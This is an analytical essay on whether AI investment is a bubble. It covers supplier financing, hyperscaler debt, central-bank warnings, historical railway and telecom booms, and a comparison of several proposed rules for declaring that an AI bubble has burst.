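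Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which use its chips. The European Central Bank concluded that such deals inflate the expected revenues of both sides, because a company's reported demand depends partly on its own financing decisions. These stakes can also raise profits. Part of the "other income" of Alphabet and Amazon comes from increases in the value of their stakes in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both.

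Suppliers also support customers without buying shares. According to 许 in *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”*, Nvidia has guaranteed some smaller cloud companies a minimum income for six years, which reassures their lenders. Broadcom guaranteed 31 billion dollars of a 35-billion-dollar debt package for AI computing. The guaranteed notes paid 5.75% interest, while the unguaranteed notes paid 8.5%. This gap somewhat overstates the guarantee's value, because the unguaranteed notes also rank lower for repayment.

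Demand can be real even when suppliers finance it. Car makers lend to their customers, most of whom want to drive the cars. Thoelcke's sold-out chips suggest that somebody is using the computers, although some of the renters are AI developers that chip makers have also funded. Nobody has worked out how much AI spending would remain without such support. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić warned in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such deals make it difficult to tell how much customers want.

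The link also works in the other direction. If the chip maker's shares fall, it has less to invest in its customers, who then buy fewer chips. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about supporting customers. A share crash followed by a spending cut would therefore be weaker evidence of overbuilding than independent falls in shares and spending.

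### Borrowing and the central banks' warnings

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital expenditure. Croucher reports the ECB's finding that it turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers. Alphabet's was minus 9.07 billion dollars, according to Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026). Microsoft's was still positive in the third quarter, according to Ma's *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (2026). A company with negative free cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. It isn't necessarily making a loss, because equipment bought this year may earn money for several years.

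In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom*, by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, predicted that companies would move from cash flow to debt because of the scale of the investment ahead. By late October, forecasts for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle already showed capital expenditure exceeding operating cash flow in every financial year from 2026 to 2028. After the autumn results, analysts added 189 billion dollars to expected capital expenditure over those years but only 102 billion to expected cash flow.

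Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank's financial policy committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. The ECB compared the rapid move into debt with the dot-com and subprime bubbles.

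Central banks have also tried to count what the companies owe or have promised. Lichtenberg gives the ECB's and the Federal Reserve's figures, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives the Bank of England's.

| Central bank | Total (dollars) | Companies | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Over 3 trillion | Seven large technology companies | Leases not yet begun, contracts to pay whether or not the buyer uses the service, guarantees of equipment's later value |
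| ECB | Over 4 trillion | Eight, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic | Commitments that do not appear on balance sheets |
| Bank of England | Slightly over 4 trillion | Hyperscalers | Debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans |

The British and ECB totals are both about 4 trillion dollars, but one does not confirm the other because only the British total includes existing debt. The companies do not have to repay these amounts soon, but the totals matter because American accounting rules keep a lease off the balance sheet until the company starts using the building or equipment. The ECB warns that if earnings disappoint, the companies would still have to recognise these obligations gradually, and their credit ratings would suffer.

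Slok (2026) is less worried because pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds provide much more of the money than in earlier booms. They can wait decades for repayment, whereas bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Slok gives the example of a data centre that lasts 20 years, a lifespan that fits the building better than the chips. About three-quarters of Microsoft's spending in the September quarter went on short-lived equipment such as processors, so a lender may still be waiting for repayment after the equipment is obsolete. A stress test described by Chicago Booth found possible losses of up to 140 billion dollars, with most of the first losses falling outside regulated banks. The ECB also acknowledged that hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations.

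### British railways and American telecoms

Two earlier building booms show how spending can behave after share prices peak. The figures below are approximate. The telecom row uses the whole Nasdaq index for share prices because telecom companies were only part of that boom.

| Boom | Rise in shares | Peak in shares | Fall in shares | Rise in yearly spending | Peak in spending | Fall in spending |
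|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Doubled from early 1843 | August 1845 | Two-thirds by 1850 | More than fourfold from 1844 | 1847, about 44 million pounds | More than two-thirds by the early 1850s |
| American telecoms | Fourfold from 1996 | March 2000 | Three-quarters by October 2002 | Roughly doubled from 1996 | 2000 or 2001, depending on the data, at over 100 billion dollars | About half by 2003 |

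In both booms, share prices and spending each rose and fell far enough to meet a loose version of Lind's definition. Railway construction reached about 7% of British national income in 1847. The four hyperscalers plan to spend the equivalent of a little over 2% of American GDP in 2026, some of it abroad.

In both the railway and telecom busts, spending fell later than share prices, so anyone who waited for it to fall before announcing a bust would have been late. Railway spending peaked about two years after railway shares. Parliament had already authorised the lines, and investors had paid only part of the price of their shares and had to pay the rest when the company asked. Directors therefore kept collecting money and laying track while the shares sank. Many telecom companies depended instead on new borrowing, some of it from the makers of their equipment, and their spending began to fall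 within about a year.

A bust in spending is also weak evidence of whether what was built was useful. Britain kept most of its new railways. Croucher notes that demand eventually caught up with the telecoms networks, but many of the companies that built them had gone bankrupt by then. The chips in AI data centres will probably not last long enough to be useful if demand comes that late, though the buildings and power connections might.

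Alphabet's trillion dollars of commitments could have much the same effect as the partly paid railway shares. JPMorgan also expects companies to raise much of the money for their 2028 projects in 2027. AI companies may therefore keep increasing their spending for a year or more after share prices fell in autumn 2026, even if those falls were the start of a bust. The smaller cloud companies are more like the telecom builders, because they rely on new loans and would have to cut back sooner.

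## Rules proposed for declaring that an AI bubble has burst

If AI companies keep building after their shares fall, as British railway companies did in the 1840s, people will disagree about whether the boom is over unless they have agreed on a test beforehand. Investor opinion is an unreliable test because it can change quickly. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the proportion of investors in Bank of America's monthly survey who thought AI stocks were in a bubble rose from 41% in September 2025 to 54% in October. Several writers and bettors have proposed fixed rules instead. Some use only prices and spending, and they take anywhere from a few months to more than five years to produce a result.

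### A halving that lasts five years

The rule that takes longest to apply comes from *Is AI a bubble?* (2025), by Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren of the technology newsletter Exponential View. They define a bubble as a fall of at least 50% in share values from their peak, lasting at least five years. They also expect the rate of productive investment, which includes capital expenditure and venture capital, to fall by 50%. They chose five years because, by their account, the troughs after the dot-com and American housing booms lasted about that long.

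This definition uses only prices and spending. Requiring both to halve is better than requiring only one, because spending can halve without anyone having made a mistake, and a brief panic can halve share prices.

The drawback of this rule is that it takes at least five years to confirm that a bubble has burst. AI shares that peaked in 2026 and halved before the end of the year could not meet the definition until late 2031. If they rose back above half their peak in the meantime, the five years would presumably start again. The Nasdaq first closed at less than half its dot-com peak in December 2000, so the rule could not have confirmed the dot-com bubble before December 2005, three years after the market bottomed.

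The rule may also exclude one of the two episodes that Azhar and Warren used to set it. American house prices fell by 39.6% in real terms after 2006, which is less than half. Many owners with large mortgages lost more than half of their stake, so the example fits only if "equity" means the home's value minus the mortgage.

Azhar and Warren write that bubbles are "impossible to diagnose in real time". They offer five gauges, each rated green, amber or red, as warnings so that investors don't have to wait until 2031.

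| Gauge | What it measures | Reading in September 2025 | Data beyond prices and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | AI capital expenditure as a share of GDP, red above 2% | About 0.9% in the United States, green | GDP |
| Industry strain | Capital expenditure divided by AI revenue | About 6, amber | Revenue |
| Revenue growth | Years for AI revenue to double | About 1, green | Revenue |
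| Valuation heat | Price-earnings ratio | About 32 for the Nasdaq, against 72 at the dot-com peak, green | Earnings |
| Funding quality | Who provides the money, on what terms, and how patient they are | "Greenish" | Judgement |

Azhar and Warren define a bubble by how prices move, but their gauges also use revenue and valuation, so their warning signs depend partly on what companies are worth. Their approach is therefore close to Lind's.

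Even the first gauge's reading depends on which spending is counted. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend a little over 2% of American GDP in 2026, which would be red if all of it counted. But Azhar and Warren count only spending inside the United States, which they assumed was about 70% of the total in 2025. If the share is the same in 2026, the four companies' plans come to about 1.6% of GDP, which is amber.

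The number of red gauges needed to signal a bubble also changed. In September 2025, Azhar's rule of thumb was that two reds meant a bubble and that it was time to sell. By November, two reds meant only caution and a bubble required three, according to *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025). One gauge, industry strain, had turned red by then, partly because it now used actual revenue for the past twelve months instead of forecasts of the year's revenue. Both articles put investment at about six times revenue.

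The newer, stricter rule fits history less well. In the September essay, two gauges were red before the telecoms crash (revenue growth and funding quality) and two before the dot-com crash (industry strain and valuations). Unless Azhar has since revised those readings, the newer rule would have signalled only caution before either crash.

### Three events from a list

Polymarket is a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price roughly gives the traders' estimate of its probability. Its contract Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* pays out if at least three events from a list occur by the deadline. The events include:

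- Nvidia's shares closing 50% below their all-time high
- a large semiconductor fund, the iShares SOXX, closing 40% below its own high
- a 50% fall from the all-time high among hardware suppliers such as Arista Networks and Super Micro Computer
- the bankruptcy of OpenAI
- the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip falling below one dollar an hour.

A single wave of selling could easily bring down Nvidia, the semiconductor fund and the hardware suppliers together, which would be enough to meet the contract's requirement of three events. The contract can therefore pay out on share prices alone, even though requiring three events appears to guard against a false alarm from one company. It can pay out on the day of the third event, and Polymarket has no provision for reversing the result if the shares recover a month later.

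The rental price is the most original item. It should fall if companies have built too many data centres, because there would be more computing power than customers want. By August 2026 it was rising. Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* puts the hourly price implied by contracts on Kalshi, another prediction market, at about $2.75, up from $1.70 in March. It would have to fall by 64% to reach one dollar.

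However, a chip's rental price is more likely to fall below a fixed floor as the chip ages. If newer chips pushed the H100's price down by 30% a year from $2.75, it would drop below one dollar in just under three years, even without a bust. Using a floor for the newest widely rented chip would avoid this, but someone would have to decide when to replace one chip with the next.

Traders thought a burst in 2026 was unlikely. The contract for a burst by the end of the year fell from 24% in the first months of the year to 6% by 10 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Some of that decline reflects the shorter time left in the year. A few days earlier, *Is AI a bubble?*, a post on X by Henrikh (2026), put the market odds at 10% by New Year and 21% by the middle of 2027.

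24/7 Wall St. was wrong to read the 6% as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December", because investors could lose nearly half their money and traders who had bet against a burst would still be paid in full. Nvidia's shares had peaked four days before, and their fall that autumn did not quite meet the contract's condition for Nvidia.

### Revenue instead of share prices

In May 2025 two users of the Effective Altruism Forum made a bet that avoided share prices altogether. As Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) explain in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus Abramovitch would pay Remmelt 25,000 dollars if there was a crash by the end of 2026, and would receive 5,000 if there was not. At those odds, Remmelt would break even if the chance of a crash was one in six. A crash meant that at least two of these three things happened:

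| Company | Revenue counted | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Annual, 2025 or 2026 | 1.6 billion dollars |
| Anthropic | Annual, 2025 or 2026 | 400 million dollars |
| Nvidia | Data-centre revenue in any quarter to the end of 2026 | 8.5 billion dollars |

Remmelt first suggested measures of investment, such as the amount of venture capital going into AI. Abramovitch objected to any measure that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could move. Share prices have the same weakness. In the autumn of 2026, worries about interest rates and trouble in Nvidia's management both contributed to the fall in prices.

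They also considered Anthropic's valuation and the size of its next funding round. Remmelt feared that the company's executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless they had to, as homeowners do in a downturn. Abramovitch pointed out that a low threshold for new funding could be met by accident if a company topped up an earlier round.

The compromise had a serious drawback, because the bet's terms did not cover the kind of crash Remmelt thought most likely, in which investment fell but subscription revenue largely held up. A reader noticed the mismatch within minutes. Eleven days later, Remmelt had cut his estimate of his chances of winning from a quarter to an eighth. Abramovitch had put Remmelt's chances at about 4%, mostly because fraud or internal turmoil might bring down one of the companies.

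The floors were also soon out of date. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was 13.1 billion dollars, eight times its floor, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. The commenter estimated that OpenAI had taken in at least another 3.3 billion in January and February 2026. By that estimate, OpenAI had already passed its floor for 2026 and would have stayed above it even if every customer had cancelled in March. Anthropic had passed its floor too, and Nvidia alone could not decide the bet. A crash under these terms was therefore no longer possible, and Abramovitch asked for his money.

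A threshold that rose with the companies' revenue would work better, such as half of their highest quarterly revenue so far. It would detect a collapse in demand within months, and an interest-rate scare would rarely trigger it. But it could still miss a crash in which shareholders lost most of their money while customers kept paying.

### A 20% fall, and a fortune lost as fast as it was made

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, separates two claims that people may be making when they call AI a bubble. The first is that the Nasdaq will fall by 20% and stay down for six months. The second is that AI companies' valuations are implausible. Anyone can check the first claim against published prices within a year or so. The second is a judgement about value, which people could make today but would not agree on.

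The price test is clear but only weakly tied to AI. In 2022 the Nasdaq fell by more than a third and then stayed at least 20% below its old peak for well over six months, mainly because interest rates were rising. By this standard, an AI bubble would have burst around the time ChatGPT launched. The forecast could also come true while AI companies kept most of their value, because it requires a fall of only 20%. The fall of November 2026 stopped just short of 20%.

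Dhaval Joshi, until recently a strategist at BCA Research, told Lichtenberg (2026) in *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says* that a market is in a bubble if you can make a fortune within weeks or months and then lose all of it at least as quickly. His rule sets no percentages. He thinks AI has produced a series of such bubbles, first in software shares, then in silver, which almost trebled in price because data centres need good electrical conductors, and then in chip makers.

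His definition requires the fall to take no longer than the rise, so it fits history's slower manias poorly. It excludes Japanese house prices after 1990 and British railway share prices, both of which took longer to fall than to rise.

Joshi's approach also shows how much depends on the choice of series. Suppose four groups of AI assets are each worth 100, and one trebles and then falls back to 100 while the others stay flat. That group has lost two-thirds of its peak value, but the total has fallen by only a third, from 600 to 400. Joshi would count this as a bubble, even though the total would suggest only a bad year.

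One objection is that markets are meant to try out ideas and correct them. Joshi replies that ordinary correction should not be so large or so fast, but Pástor and Veronesi show with their model that speed is weak evidence of a mistake. Joshi himself relies on fundamentals to explain why a particular boom was a bubble. He argues that silver could not be worth three times as much because other metals also conduct electricity, and that chip makers' profit margins must shrink once supply catches up with demand.

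He also relies on fundamentals to judge a boom before it ends, and calls these judgments "educated guesses". In August 2026 he said the chip boom was already unwinding, but Nvidia's shares did not peak until October. Even if he was right about the direction, an investor who sold the shares short in August would have had to bear losses while they rose.

### The same three outcomes under all five rules

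The rules are easiest to compare using hypothetical cases. Suppose AI shares make up half the Nasdaq's value when it peaks in late 2026, other shares stay flat, and AI revenue keeps growing.

In the first case, AI share prices double in a year, fall steadily by 55% over the next six months, and climb steadily back to their peak over the following eighteen months. Spending dips only slightly. In the second, AI companies halve their capital expenditure within a year while share prices hold. In the third, AI share prices and AI spending each fall by about 9% a year for ten years, until both are 60% below their peaks, and then stay there. The table assumes that Polymarket and the two bettors keep renewing their terms, and it uses only the part of Mowshowitz's contrast that concerns prices.

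| Rule | Crash with recovery in two years | Spending halves, shares hold | Ten-year decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azhar and Warren | No | No | Yes, in 2039 |
| Polymarket | Yes, in the sixth month | No, unless chip shares crash | Depends on the wording |
| Remmelt and Abramovitch | No | No | No |
| Mowshowitz's price test | Yes, in the eleventh month | No | Yes, after about six years |
| Joshi | Yes, in the sixth month | No | No |

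The rules disagree most about the crash because they differ on how long a fall must last. A share index that drops 55% and recovers in this way is below half its peak for only about two months. Azhar and Warren's rule would not count it even if they shortened their five years to three months. Mowshowitz's test also has a waiting period, but requires a much smaller fall. The Nasdaq would lose 27.5% and stay at least 20% down for six and a half months, about two weeks longer than the test requires, so the crash would qualify. If AI shares made up 40% of the Nasdaq instead of half, it would be at least 20% down for only about two months, and the crash would not qualify. Lind's original cut-offs have no waiting period, so the crash would count as a bubble under them.

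No rule declares a burst when spending alone halves. Only Azhar and Warren's rule includes spending, and it also requires shares to halve. Polymarket's contract could still pay out if spending halved, because most of its conditions concern companies that sell chips and equipment. If the hyperscalers halved their orders, their cash flow would improve and their shares might rise, while Nvidia and the other suppliers crashed. Traders who had bet on a burst would then be paid even though AI shares as a whole had lost nothing.

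In the slow decline, AI shares take more than seven years to halve, and Azhar and Warren's rule adds another five years before the bubble counts as burst. Joshi's rule would never count this decline as a burst, because nobody loses a fortune quickly in it. Mowshowitz's test uses the Nasdaq, so its result also depends on the shares of companies that have nothing to do with AI. If those shares stayed flat, the Nasdaq would be down 20% after five and a half years, but if they rose by 5% a year, it would never fall that far.

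Polymarket's result depends on how one reads its requirement that the events must have occurred "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe". If an event is the day a price first crosses its line, the semiconductor fund and Nvidia would not count together, because the fund would cross about two years earlier. If a price only has to be below its line, all the prices would count from the eighth year onwards.

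The table cannot show the second half of Mowshowitz's contrast, which is whether valuations at the peak were implausible. They may have been implausible in all three cases or in none, and later events would not settle the question.

### An early verdict or a reliable one

Six months after the peak, the chart of a crash that will reverse looks exactly like the chart of one that will last, so any rule applied then has to treat them alike. Azhar and Warren can tell them apart only because they wait, and no better cut-off would remove the need to wait.

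An early verdict can be wrong, as the slump of 2022 shows. By October, the fall in Nvidia's share price would easily have met Polymarket's condition for the company. ChatGPT appeared a month later and the AI boom began. Anyone who had taken the fall as proof that demand for Nvidia's chips was finished would have been badly wrong, whereas a five-year rule would never have confirmed that conclusion.

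A rule that does not require prices to fall can give a verdict even earlier. Grantham's rule, which compares prices with their own trend, already indicated a bubble in January 2026. The Nasdaq kept rising, then lost all of the year's gain in the autumn. His rule sets no time limit for a fall, so whether he was early or wrong depends on how long one is willing to wait.

The right balance between speed and certainty depends on the consequences of a mistake. A bettor needs a final result that both sides accept, even if it is a little arbitrary. A historian can wait five years, but a bank supervisor needs an answer sooner and can accept less certainty, because a crash can ruin borrowers even if the shares later recover. For a supervisor, a quick rule with some false alarms is better than Azhar and Warren's, which would confirm the danger years after the losses.
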